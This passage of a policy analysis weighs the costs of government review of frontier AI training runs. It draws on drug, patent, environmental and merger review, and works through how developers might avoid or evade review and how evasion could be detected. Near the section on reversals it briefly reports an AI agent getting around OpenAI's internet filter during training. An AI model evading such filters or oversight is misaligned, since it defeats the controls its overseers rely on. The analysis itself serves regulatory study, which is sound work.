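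A lease with a 90-day exit right would cap the idle cost at $592 million. A developer that owned its chips could sell them, but a buyer for 100,000 at once might want a discount.

Cancelling the run would often be cheaper than waiting. In the earlier example of a model that would bring in $1.5 billion, withdrawing at the start limited the loss to about $900 million. Leaving an H100 cluster idle costs that much in about 138 days. A developer that expected a longer review, and had no other use for the chips in the meantime, would lose less by cancelling on the first day. It could also train the model in a country that doesn't require a review.

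For a long review, most of the cost would come from delaying the model rather than idling the chips. Epoch AI puts the median lead for a new model at about seven weeks, so the leading model could change about 16 times in 2.2 years. A developer that waited that long would lose its whole lead and probably many of its customers. It also wouldn't want to train the model it had applied for. If algorithms keep tripling in efficiency every year, a run that needs 90 days now would need only eight days on the same cluster after 2.2 years.

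### Where construction is a poor guide

A company that wants to build a wind farm or a pipeline can usually wait for its permit before it buys most of the equipment, so a delay costs it money but doesn't leave billions of dollars of equipment idle. The NEPA record therefore comes mostly from applicants who lost fairly little money with each extra day. The Army Corps blamed many of its late assessments partly or wholly on "applicant delay", and it closed several applications because the applicant had stopped responding. An AI developer losing $6.6 million a day would answer the reviewer's questions much sooner. CEQ's times include delays of this kind, so they probably overstate how long a government would need to review a training run.

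Much of the work in a NEPA review also has no obvious counterpart in AI. The reasons agencies gave for missing deadlines include consultations over endangered species and historic sites, state water quality certificates, and unmapped wetlands. An assessment of a road project in South Carolina attracted more than 3,000 public comments. A review of a training run would mostly involve one agency, one company and a set of confidential documents. But there is no agreed method for predicting what a model will be able to do before it exists, as there is for surveying a wetland, so a reviewer and the developer could spend a long time arguing about the model's capabilities.

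NEPA governs only procedure, so a finding of serious damage doesn't have to stop a project. The reviewer of a training run, by contrast, would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, which would give both sides more reason to contest the evidence. This could make an AI review slower than a NEPA review of similar scope and difficulty.

NEPA's share of a construction project's delay is uncertain. Zapatka and Landau point to finance, staffing and supply chains as overlooked causes, and the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends environmental regulation, argues that reviews are rarely the main cause. A builder can look for finance and apply for other permits during the review, so a two-year review may delay construction by much less than two years. The same is true of a training run if the review starts before the cluster is ready. In the cost formula, *d* is the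 number of days the review delays the run, which can be far smaller than the number of days it lasts.

The Supreme Court's approach in *Seven County* would also fit AI badly. Under it, an agency reviewing a railway can leave out the effects of separate projects the railway might encourage. But most of the harm people fear from a frontier model would come after training, from what the developer, its customers or the model itself did later. Limiting the review to the training run would make it quick but exclude most of what it was meant to assess.

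Finally, a plan for a training run can't stay much the same for two years, as a highway design can. Engineers keep changing the data and the training recipe until the run starts, and often after that. Design changes already delay NEPA reviews. The Coast Guard had nearly finished assessing repairs to a station in Oregon when the design changed, and it then expected to finish more than a year after the deadline. An AI developer might never finish its review if it had to reopen it after each improvement to the recipe, but freezing the plan would mean training an obsolete model.

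## Do costly delays lead reviewers to approve too readily?

A reviewer can end a developer's wait at any time by approving the run. If the reviewer approves it without any scrutiny that could have changed the decision, that is rubber-stamping, and the developer has paid for a delay that made nobody safer. No government reviews training runs yet, so the evidence has to come from reviews of drugs, patents and environmental permits. It shows clearly that deadlines make reviewers hurry. The evidence that hurried approvals turn out worse is weaker, and researchers still dispute it.

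### How delay costs put pressure on a reviewer

A developer can estimate what each day of review costs it. Under the earlier assumptions, a developer that waits 42 days with a standard H100 cluster loses $138 million in idle compute and $776 million from the later release, or about $22 million a day. The $776 million is largely guesswork, but the developer knows its own accounts and can present the total as a fact.

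The reviewer has no comparable figure for the value of another day's work. Suppose a flaw in the training plan would eventually cause $100 billion of damage, and that each day of delay costs society the same $22 million it costs the developer. Another day of review is then worthwhile if it has a better than 1 in 4,600 chance of finding the flaw and preventing the damage. A reviewer might believe the chance is higher but couldn't prove it, and nobody would see a disaster that the review had prevented.

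*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the same imbalance in other agencies. A missed deadline is easy to see, and Congress can punish it quickly by cutting the agency's budget, while the damage from a bad decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. Applicants also tend to have allies. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) notes that companies and patient groups usually campaign for drugs to be approved.

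A reviewer also depends on the applicant for information. New drug applications can run to 100,000 pages, and the company supplies the trial results in them. A reviewer of an AI training run would probably depend on the developer even more, because the model doesn't exist yet and only the developer has tested the training recipe on smaller models. If the agency has few staff and the developer answers every question within hours, most of the delay will be the agency's own reading time, and the agency will have to explain why it needs another week.

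A reviewer can't keep asking questions after the deadline. If the law lets a run start when time runs out, a reviewer who hasn't decided has in effect approved it. If the law requires an explicit decision, the reviewer usually needs reasons for refusing that would survive an appeal, and may not have them if merely uneasy about the run.

Deadlines can also make rejection more likely. In *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays*, a report for the R Street Institute, Rossetti (2021) warns that agencies unable to meet a deadline might reject projects they would otherwise have approved. According to Carpenter and colleagues, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects a drug before the deadline, it often just hands the work back to the company, at little risk to its own reputation. An agency reviewing AI training runs could do something similar by calling an application incomplete.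 Whether the pressure favors approval or refusal depends on which is easier to defend, and a loss of $22 million a day makes refusal harder to defend.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

The FDA is the best place to test this, because Congress introduced deadlines partway through a long record of decisions. In the two decades before 1992, the agency faced no time limit on reviews of new drugs. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide nine in ten applications on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, a limit Congress cut to 10 months in 1997. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

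The average FDA drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Both the deadlines and the extra staff presumably contributed.

Carpenter and colleagues used 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008 to estimate, for each month of a review, how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Reviews before 1992 show no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 under the original deadline and in month 10 after Congress shortened it, although the drop after month 10 was not statistically significant. The change in the deadline probably caused the peak to move.

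The drop after the deadline would matter to an AI developer too. Once the FDA is late with a drug, approving it no longer helps the agency meet its annual target, so the agency has much less reason to hurry. A developer whose review ran past the deadline might likewise wait far longer than planned. That gives both sides a reason to settle remaining doubts quickly in the last few days before the deadline.

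These figures show that approvals come sooner when a deadline is near. Because they cover only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, they can't show that it approves drugs it would otherwise have refused. They also measure the effect of deadlines, not of delay costs, and nobody in this dispute tested whether companies that lose more money per day get more lenient reviews. The link between cost and haste was political, since the deadlines came from a bargain between Congress, the FDA, the drug industry and patient advocates who wanted treatments sooner. AI developers with idle clusters would have strong reason to seek a similar bargain.

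### Did the hurried approvals cause more harm?

A study by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that received more time. The FDA objected at once, saying it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official in the FDA's drug centre, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the drugs approved just before a deadline were typical of new drugs.

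Carpenter later acknowledged mistakes in the data but said the FDA's own records also contained errors and the conclusion still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs the FDA approved near its deadlines between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change the result noticeably.

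The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered a longer period and used more measures of safety. In a sample of 337 drugs, it compared those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status, the year and the company's experience. The ranges in this table come from the study's standard errors.

| Later problem | Near-deadline drugs relative to others | 95% range |
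|---|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (drugs approved since 1996) | 1.7 times the rate | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a dosage form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The estimate for withdrawals is the most dramatic, but its range is so wide that it says little about the size of the effect.

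The study also offers some evidence of what reviewers skipped. Drugs under the deadline system were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. Among drugs under deadlines, those near the limit also seemed to get fewer committee reviews, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff said they lacked time for debate and rushed to finish drug labels at the end of a review. A rushed label can cause harm even if approving the drug was the right decision, because doctors rely on it for doses and warnings.

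In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the 2012 result, arguing that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and that its data contained several clear errors. When they corrected the data and added the missing variables, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the 2008 reply on the FDA's side, and Carpenter was defending his own earlier work.

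Healio (2017) reports on an independent study in which Downing and colleagues followed a set of new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and found that 32% had a safety problem serious enough to prompt a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a safety notice. Near-deadline approvals made up 23.6% of the total, far below Throckmorton's "vast majority", which suggests that much of the dispute depends on how "near-deadline" is defined. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times as many safety events as the rest, with a range of 1.2 to 3.05. The outcomes differ from those in the 2012 study, but a doubling is more believable than a sevenfold increase.

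Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, so faster review isn't necessarily worse. The simplest explanation is that reviewers finish easy cases early. That is also the main problem with all the deadline studies. If difficult drugs take longer to assess, more of them will still be under review when the deadline arrives, and they may be more dangerous however carefully the FDA examines them.

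But the 2008 study found that drugs that missed the deadline did better than those that just met it. If difficulty explained everything, the late drugs should have been the most dangerous. The FDA may have used the extra time to fix their problems, or doctors may have prescribed them less, so that fewer problems came to light.

### The December rush

Cohen and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by looking for haste on dates unrelated to how hard a drug is to assess. Their data cover 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would fall in each month, but December had 15% of the American approvals and 21% of those elsewhere. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

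No formal deadline explains this pattern. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, and review targets differ from country to country. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before a holiday or a new year. The December surge was larger when an agency had approved few drugs earlier in the year, and drugs approved in those busy Decembers had even more reported side effects.

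Drugs approved in December were linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths than similar drugs approved in other months. They were no more novel, and companies didn't seem to time their applications to benefit from the rush. Cohen and colleagues very roughly estimate that the rush causes 1,400 to 9,000 additional deaths a year. This estimate depends on side-effect reports, which miss many cases and tend to be more numerous for popular drugs, so it is much less certain than the evidence on timing.

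An AI agency would have far fewer applications to review, which should reduce this kind of haste. But developers watch each other closely and may want to start runs at about the same time. If four applications arrived in one month, a small agency could face a rush like the one in December.

### Patents and environmental reviews

Patent offices offer more direct evidence that reviewers with less time approve more. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) compared American patent examiners' decisions before and after promotions, each of which reduces the time an examiner gets per application. After a promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions, made fewer of the rejections that take long to write, and granted more patents. Because the study compares each examiner with themselves, the result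 doesn't depend on some examiners being stricter than others. However, time is not the only thing that changes, since promoted examiners also have more experience and less supervision.

American patent law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can show a reason to refuse it, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding one has to grant the patent. A review of training runs would put the same burden on the reviewer if it approved any run to which the reviewer had no objection. If the developer instead had to prove the run safe, lack of time would lead to more refusals or more delay.

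Environmental reviews under NEPA suggest that haste may also lead to more lawsuits. Rossetti draws on a study by Ruple and Race of 1,499 federal court cases, which found that agencies with shorter reviews were more likely to be sued. The Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years to complete an impact statement and faced 1.4 times the expected number of lawsuits. The Federal Highway Administration took 6.9 years and faced only 0.3 times the expected number.

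This compares agencies that do very different work, so it proves little by itself. Environmental groups may care more about logging in a national forest than about widening a road. But the court results suggest some of the complaints had merit. The government won 69.8% of all NEPA cases but only 58.3% of those about whether an impact statement was adequate.

The average impact statement shrank from 903 pages in 2017 to 481 in 2019, under the first Trump administration, and reviews became a little faster. Rossetti had no litigation data for those years, so he couldn't tell whether the shorter documents were worse or just less padded. To meet the 2023 deadlines, an agency could decide that a project needs only an environmental assessment or qualifies for an exclusion. Without government-wide figures on assessments, such a shift would be hard to detect.

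### Are reviewers too cautious to begin with?

Pressure to approve does no harm if it only offsets an existing bias towards refusal or delay. When an approved drug kills patients, newspapers write about it and Congress holds hearings. Patients who die while a good drug is under review are much harder to identify, so an official who wants to avoid blame will delay approval by asking for another study.

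Economists and doctors have made this argument about the FDA for decades, calling the delay before patients get a drug that works "drug lag". From the 1970s to the 1990s, the agency's critics complained less about rejections than about how long it took to approve good drugs. The Mercatus Center, a research group that favours free markets, adds that an overly strict agency leads companies to develop fewer drugs, because each one costs more to bring to market.

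Cohen and colleagues accept that if the FDA is normally too strict, a month of laxer review might do more good than harm, even with the additional deaths. They can count the side effects of drugs approved in December but not the patients those drugs helped. Carpenter and colleagues likewise say that the deadlines may have had a net benefit.

Some people who had pushed for faster approval later changed their minds. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said that campaigners and regulators had unleashed toxic drugs on the market without solid evidence that they worked. The deadlines harmed people they were meant to help, though one activist's regret is not enough to establish whether faster approval saved lives overall.

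An agency reviewing AI models might well be too cautious. It would be new, with no record of harmless approvals to point to, and its officials would take the blame if a model they approved caused a disaster. Users who went without a better model for six weeks would go as unnoticed as the patients in the drug-lag argument.

A patient who would have benefited from an unapproved drug often never learns of it, but an AI developer knows what it is losing during a review and employs lobbyists to tell officials. Since the developer bears much of the cost of delay, officials are less likely to ignore that cost in an AI review.

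Delay costs are also a poor way to correct excessive caution. If the standard is too strict, the agency should lower it for everyone. Cohen and colleagues note that if an agency is too strict with every drug, it makes no sense to relax the standard only for those it happens to consider in December. In an AI review, the pressure to hurry would be strongest for the largest clusters, which cost the most to leave idle. But governments use compute thresholds because they expect the largest runs to carry the greatest risk, so those reviews need the most attention.

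### How to recognise a rubber stamp

A quick approval may mean that the reviewer barely looked, or that the application was good. The refusal rate is an obvious clue. The FDA receives 100 to 150 applications for new drugs a year and approves about 60% of them, according to figures Cohen and colleagues cite. An agency that never refuses anything deserves suspicion, but its applicants may have dropped their weak proposals before applying. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never reach approval. An AI agency should therefore count applications that developers withdraw and runs they redesign after the first meeting, as well as refusals.

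The conditions attached to an approval can matter as much as refusals. When the FDA approves a drug, it also decides the dose, the permitted uses and the warnings. A reviewer of training runs might approve one on condition that the developer improves its security or stops for tests halfway through. Such conditions count as scrutiny only if they change what the developer does, so copying them from the developer's own safety plan would only make the approval look stricter.

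Bunched decisions are only a warning sign, because people tend to use the time they have, as Throckmorton's objection implies. Bunching is more worrying if the late decisions also involve fewer questions, outside experts or conditions than the early ones, which is why the advisory-committee evidence is so useful.

Later reversals are the closest thing to a direct test of whether reviewers approve too readily, but full reversals are rare. Downing and colleagues counted only three withdrawals, compared with 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety notices. An agency may never reverse itself because its decisions were good or because it stopped checking them. Outside bodies can help by reviewing those decisions, as courts do with environmental reviews.

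### Ten decisions a year

All these tests work better with many cases, and an AI agency would have few. If five companies each start two frontier runs a year, the agency will make ten decisions a year. Even if it approves all ten, its standards could be strict enough to refuse up to 26% of such applications on average, because a fairly strict reviewer can go a year without refusing any. After 30 approvals in a row, that figure falls to about 10%, but that takes three years, and by then the models will be very different.

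There would be too few cases for a comparison like the one in the 2012 drug study. At ten cases a year, it would take about 34 years to collect 337 decisions, and even that sample didn't settle the argument about the FDA.

Bunching of decisions just before the deadline would show up sooner. If an agency had 60 days for each review and its decisions fell evenly over that period, the chance of five or more out of ten falling in the last six days would be about 1 in 600. One year of decisions could therefore be enough to detect a strong deadline effect, but not to tell whether the late decisions were bad.

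Reversals could come too late. Among the drugs that had a safety problem in the study by Downing and colleagues, the median time from approval to the first problem was 4.2 years. With a similar lag, an AI agency would approve about 40 more runs before it learned much about the first. Problems with AI models may appear faster, since millions of people can start using a new model within days. Some appear before release. The agent that got around OpenAI's internet filter in September 2026 did so during a training run.

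With so few cases, examining each decision closely makes more sense than relying on rates. An auditor could compare the plan the developer submitted with the plan the agency approved, and check whether the reviewer's questions led to any of the changes. A second team could also review some of the same files without a deadline and without knowing the first decision, even while training was under way. If the second team often objected to runs that the first reviewers had approved, haste would be a likely reason.

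Another check is to compare the capability forecast behind each approval with tests on the finished model, which for a 90-day run would be possible about three months later. A single miss would prove little. But if models kept turning out more capable than their developers had predicted, and the agency kept accepting new forecasts without asking for a wider margin, that would be strong evidence that it was approving runs too readily.

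## Do costly delays lead developers to avoid review?

A developer that doesn't want to wait can press the reviewer to hurry, or it can skip review. It can avoid the rule lawfully, for instance by making its training run small enough to be exempt, or evade it unlawfully, for instance by starting a covered run without approval. Penalties can deter evasion, but only a better-drafted rule can reduce avoidance.

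No AI developer is publicly known to have changed a training run because of a legal threshold, but this is weak evidence that none would. The thresholds now in force require paperwork but don't make developers wait, so developers have had little to gain by staying below them. Developers also rarely publish how much compute a run used, and an outsider couldn't tell whether a run had been shrunk for legal or financial reasons. Better evidence comes from company mergers, where a change in the law showed what businesses do when a review no longer applies to them.

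### How a run could escape review

The simplest response to a compute threshold is to train a slightly smaller model. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, 42 days of progress makes up for about 12% less compute. A developer whose plan was 10% over the threshold might therefore accept a smaller model to escape a six-week review. For a two-year review the equivalent cut is 89%, so even a developer far above the threshold might be tempted to train a smaller model. The comparison is rough, because the smaller model stays weaker until its successor arrives, while a delayed model can use the newer methods, but the developer also saves compute by training the smaller model.

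A developer could also divide the work among several smaller runs or affiliated companies. If the law counts each run separately, each part might stay below a threshold that the whole project would cross. Belfield lists advances in distributed training, which spreads one run across separate sites, among the developments that would weaken compute-based regulation.

If the rule covers only pretraining, a developer could rely more on reinforcement learning to improve its model, or let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. Developers already have technical reasons to do both, so a regulator would struggle to show that the law had caused the shift.

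Developers can lawfully avoid review by training abroad if the statute covers only domestic runs. Belfield writes of governments overseeing models trained in their territory or by companies headquartered there. If a US statute included the headquarters test, it would also cover an American company's runs in other countries, and the company would have to move both its headquarters and its training to avoid review.

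Starting a training run before approval evades review. A developer might defend an early start by calling the first weeks of the run an experiment, so a statute would need to define when training begins.

### What happened when the merger threshold rose

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the US antitrust agencies and wait 10 to 30 days before closing it. In 2001 Congress raised the notification threshold from $10–15 million to $50 million. The agencies could still challenge smaller mergers, but companies no longer had to report them.

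*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared mergers that the change exempted with larger ones that companies still had to report, before and after 2001. It also compared mergers between competitors, which are more likely to harm customers, with other mergers. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at about 324 a year. Over ten years, these mergers combined businesses with more than $50 billion of output, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

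The study is good evidence that companies respond to a review threshold, but it doesn't show that they do so to save time. Every exempt merger avoided the wait, so if the wait had been the main obstacle, mergers between companies that didn't compete should have risen too. Competitors accounted for almost all of the increase, so companies seem mainly to have wanted to escape scrutiny that might have blocked their deal. Delay may have played some part, because competitors presumably face the longest investigations. But a few weeks' wait costs most merging companies far less than the $22 million a day estimated earlier for an AI developer, so mergers can't show how much avoidance such an expensive wait would cause.

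In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but doesn't accept that the additional ones did harm. Wollmann sorted companies into broad industry categories, and two firms in the same category may not compete. The agencies also blocked few mergers, about 13 a year before the change and nine a year after it, so the data can't show whether they would have blocked many of the additional ones. Some companies may have been avoiding a mistaken refusal or unnecessary legal bills.

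Wollmann's research on kidney dialysis clinics answers part of this objection, because the clinics compete in small local markets that are easier to define. According to *How to Get Away With Merger* (2019), many acquisitions had less than a 5% chance of being blocked when they were exempt from notification, but would otherwise have had more than a 95% chance. The results show that the power to block deals has little effect when the agency isn't told about them, though evidence from one industry can't establish whether the higher threshold did harm overall.

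### Deals just below the line

Some companies also seem to adjust a deal's price to keep it below the notification threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart report that an abnormally high number of US deals between 2001 and 2019 fell just below it (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The cluster moved each year as the threshold rose. It didn't appear in the hotel and property industries, which are exempt from notification, or around the following year's threshold. These checks make coincidence unlikely.

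The contracts suggest that buyers did this by paying less up front and offering sellers other benefits, such as a job for the chief executive after the sale or further payments if the business did well. Deals near the threshold were also more likely to involve direct competitors. After such deals, rivals' share prices and retail prices for the products concerned rose, consistent with weaker competition.

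Wollmann's appendix doesn't show the same cluster at the original $50 million threshold. He counted 12 deals between $49.75 million and $49.95 million, 19 between $50.05 million and $50.25 million, and 293 at exactly $50 million. The last count mostly reflects a preference for round numbers, which makes manipulation hard to see there. Since 2005 the threshold has risen with the economy to less round numbers, so the later years in Kepler and colleagues' data are a clearer test.

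Wollmann also points out that the Act forbids manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification. A buyer that disguises a $55 million price as $49 million breaks this rule, but an outsider would see the same figure as in an honestly negotiated $49 million deal, which the rule doesn't cover. A compute threshold would create a similar problem if a developer could choose which experiments, failed attempts and later stages to count towards the total.

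What counts toward a reporting threshold can matter more than where the threshold is set. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* describes a Federal Trade Commission inquiry that found more than 1,000 unreported mergers by the five largest US technology companies over a decade. Many would have been reportable if the threshold had counted debt, deferred pay and later payments to the sellers.

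The same work found that companies became more secretive once they were exempt. By the end of the period, mergers with undisclosed prices had risen by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Lawyers had warned clients that an announcement could alert the authorities. An AI developer just below a compute threshold would have a similar reason to publish less about how it trained its model, and the government would then know less about the runs closest to the threshold.

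### Projects in pieces

Environmental law has long had to deal with the splitting of projects into parts, which lawyers call segmentation. *What Are You Looking At?*, an article on energy and mineral projects, describes the issue as whether an agency should analyse several federal actions as one. A project that would need a full environmental impact statement may, if divided, need only a shorter assessment for each part.

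*Clogging the Pipeline* (Rigney, 2015) analyses a prominent case, *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC*. A gas company had upgraded one pipeline through four connected projects, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had assessed each separately. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission should have considered them together. The separate reviews were the commission's doing as much as the company's, and an agency facing a deadline has its own reasons to prefer several short reviews to one long one.

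Nobody seems to have a count of divided projects to compare with the merger data. Unless someone objects, a divided project looks like several small ones, and only a tiny fraction of NEPA decisions reach a court. The case therefore shows that segmentation happens, but not how often, or whether companies do it to save time.

The law against splitting a project to avoid review may also be getting weaker. In 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that contained the main rule, which required agencies to treat connected actions as one. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court excused agencies from reviewing some separate projects, as Spencer Fane's *The National Environmental Policy Act’s Scope Is Limited* explains. That ruling concerned projects that other people might build, but developers will probably also cite it when they split up their own.

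### When does breaking the rule pay?

Avoidance has no penalty, so a developer only has to ask whether it costs less than waiting. Evasion is riskier. On money alone, a developer gains by breaking the rule if the wait would cost more than the expected penalty:

C(d) > p × P

Here p is the chance that the government detects the violation, and P is the penalty. No law yet requires approval, so the EU's AI Act serves as a stand-in. Article 101 caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

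Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives almost the same figure. The maximum fine, at three per cent of revenue, would be $138 million. Leaving the standard H100 cluster idle for a 42-day wait would cost $237 million at March's rent. A company in that position would save money by breaking the rule even if it knew the government would catch it and impose the maximum fine.

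The result changes if the chips can do other work during the wait, or if the fine is based on 2026 revenue. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the maximum fine will rise to about $1.5 billion. The table shows the chance of detection at which the fine would just offset the cost of a 42-day wait.

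| Cost of the wait | Fine on 2025 revenue, $138 million | Fine on 2026 revenue, $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $24 million (90% of the compute's value recovered) | 17% | 2% |
| $118 million (half recovered) | 86% | 8% |
| $237 million (nothing recovered) | Fine too small | 16% |
| $894 million (half recovered, plus the $776 million lateness cost) | Fine too small | 59% |

Redeploying the compute during review therefore saves money and also weakens the incentive to break the rule. A developer that recovers 90% of the compute's value has little reason to avoid review, apart from finishing its model sooner.

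A fine based on last year's turnover deters companies least when they are growing quickly or have no sales yet. A start-up with no revenue would face a maximum fine of €15 million, less than three days' rent on the H100 cluster at the later price of $6.6 million a day. The table also uses the maximum fine, which the government might not impose for a first offence.

Stopping the run would make the same fine more effective. In the simple condition, a developer keeps its head start even if the government catches it. If the government halts the run and makes the developer wait anyway, the developer gains only when it escapes detection:

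(1 − p) × C(d) > p × P

If a developer caught skipping review had to pay a $138 million fine and still wait, at a cost of $237 million, a 63% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If it also had to restart the run, it would lose the compute it had already used. Halfway through a 90-day run, that compute would be worth another $254 million at March's rent.

### What the fine leaves out

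A company that broke the rule could lose much more than the fine. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day. If a fifth of that came from the EU (an invented share), a 30-day ban there would cost the company $1.1 billion in sales, eight times the fine on 2025 revenue.

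A restriction can also affect customers it was not aimed at. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the two models for all its customers to be sure of complying with June's export controls. In February, the president had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the defence department had designated it a supply-chain risk. These actions show how much business a government can put at risk without imposing a fine, though none of them punished an unapproved training run.

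Private customers might leave too. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That averages about $1.7 billion per customer. Nearly half of the company's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also supply much of its compute. If one of them cut ties with a developer that had broken the law, the developer could lose customers and chips at once.

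Reputational damage is harder to estimate, and the company that breaks the rule may not bear all of it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because rivals could share the damage, they have a reason to report a violation. Prospectuses list nearly every possible misfortune, though, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely or large the damage would be.

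A law could also make executives personally liable. An executive who might go to prison could refuse a gamble that would pay off for shareholders on average.

If all these losses brought the total penalty to $5 billion (another invented figure), an 18% chance of detection would deter a developer facing the full $894 million cost. But a government may hesitate to ban a model that its agencies and businesses rely on, so the largest developers may expect a smaller penalty than the law allows.

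### Why a large run is hard to hide

The data centre for a frontier run is almost impossible to conceal. The standard H100 cluster draws about 136 megawatts, and Belfield projected in 2024 that a run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Many steps in producing the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas the goods covered by nuclear export controls each have between six and 59 manufacturers. A government can find out who has enough chips for a frontier run by asking chipmakers, cloud providers and electricity companies.

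Letting a developer use its cluster for other work during a review reduces the cost of waiting, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to detect a training run that starts early. The developer may lawfully serve customers or run experiments, so neither the location of the chips nor the fact that they are busy shows that the run has begun. If the law required the machines to stand idle, a power meter might be enough to catch an early start.

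Belfield suggests that auditors receive anonymised reports of how the largest data centres use their chips. He also cites a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor wouldn't need to see what it was computing. Inspectors could then check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

Employees could also provide evidence of a secret run. The engineers working on it would have to keep quiet, as would colleagues who noticed that a large part of the cluster had become unavailable. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Nolan, and the company warns in its prospectus that staff who joined for its safety mission may leave if they think it has abandoned that mission.

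The release date might also reveal an early start. Suppose approval comes on day 42 and the run takes 90 days, so the model shouldn't be ready before day 132. If the developer releases it on day 95, the reviewer will ask when training began. To keep the early start secret, the developer would have to hold back the finished model, which would save the idle cost but not the lateness cost. A six-week head start could pass for an efficient run or quick testing, but a head start of a year would be very hard to explain.

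### Why it is hard to move

A developer can send its code and data abroad much faster than it can find 100,000 linked chips there. It would also keep paying for its home cluster unless it could sublet the cluster or end the lease. If arranging a foreign cluster took 60 days, moving to avoid a 42-day review would delay the model more than waiting would, but moving to avoid a two-year review would save most of the wait. A developer that already rents a large cluster in another country could switch sooner if that cluster was available.

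Export controls limit where developers can move to avoid review. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that by 2027 a developer limited to the older chips that the controls allow could pay about ten times as much for the same training. That would make moving to China expensive, but a developer could still move to an allied country that can import the best chips. Belfield proposes that governments deny chips to companies that break the rules and to countries without a certified system of oversight. If governments could enforce this, a developer that evaded review would risk losing the chips it needs to train any future model, which might deter it more than a fine.

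### As training gets cheaper

All these obstacles depend on the run being large, and the compute needed for any given capability is falling. CNAS projected that the cost of training a model with a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years as algorithms improved and computing got cheaper. Epoch AI's newer estimates for algorithms and hardware imply nearly the same drop, about 1,090-fold. At that rate, the 90-day run that uses $594 million of compute today would cost a little over $500,000 five years from now.

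Better algorithms alone would reduce the hardware needed from 100,000 H100s to about 1,200 in four years. Those chips would draw less than 2 megawatts and could sit unnoticed in an ordinary data centre. Many more companies could afford them, and a developer could easily move the work to another country.

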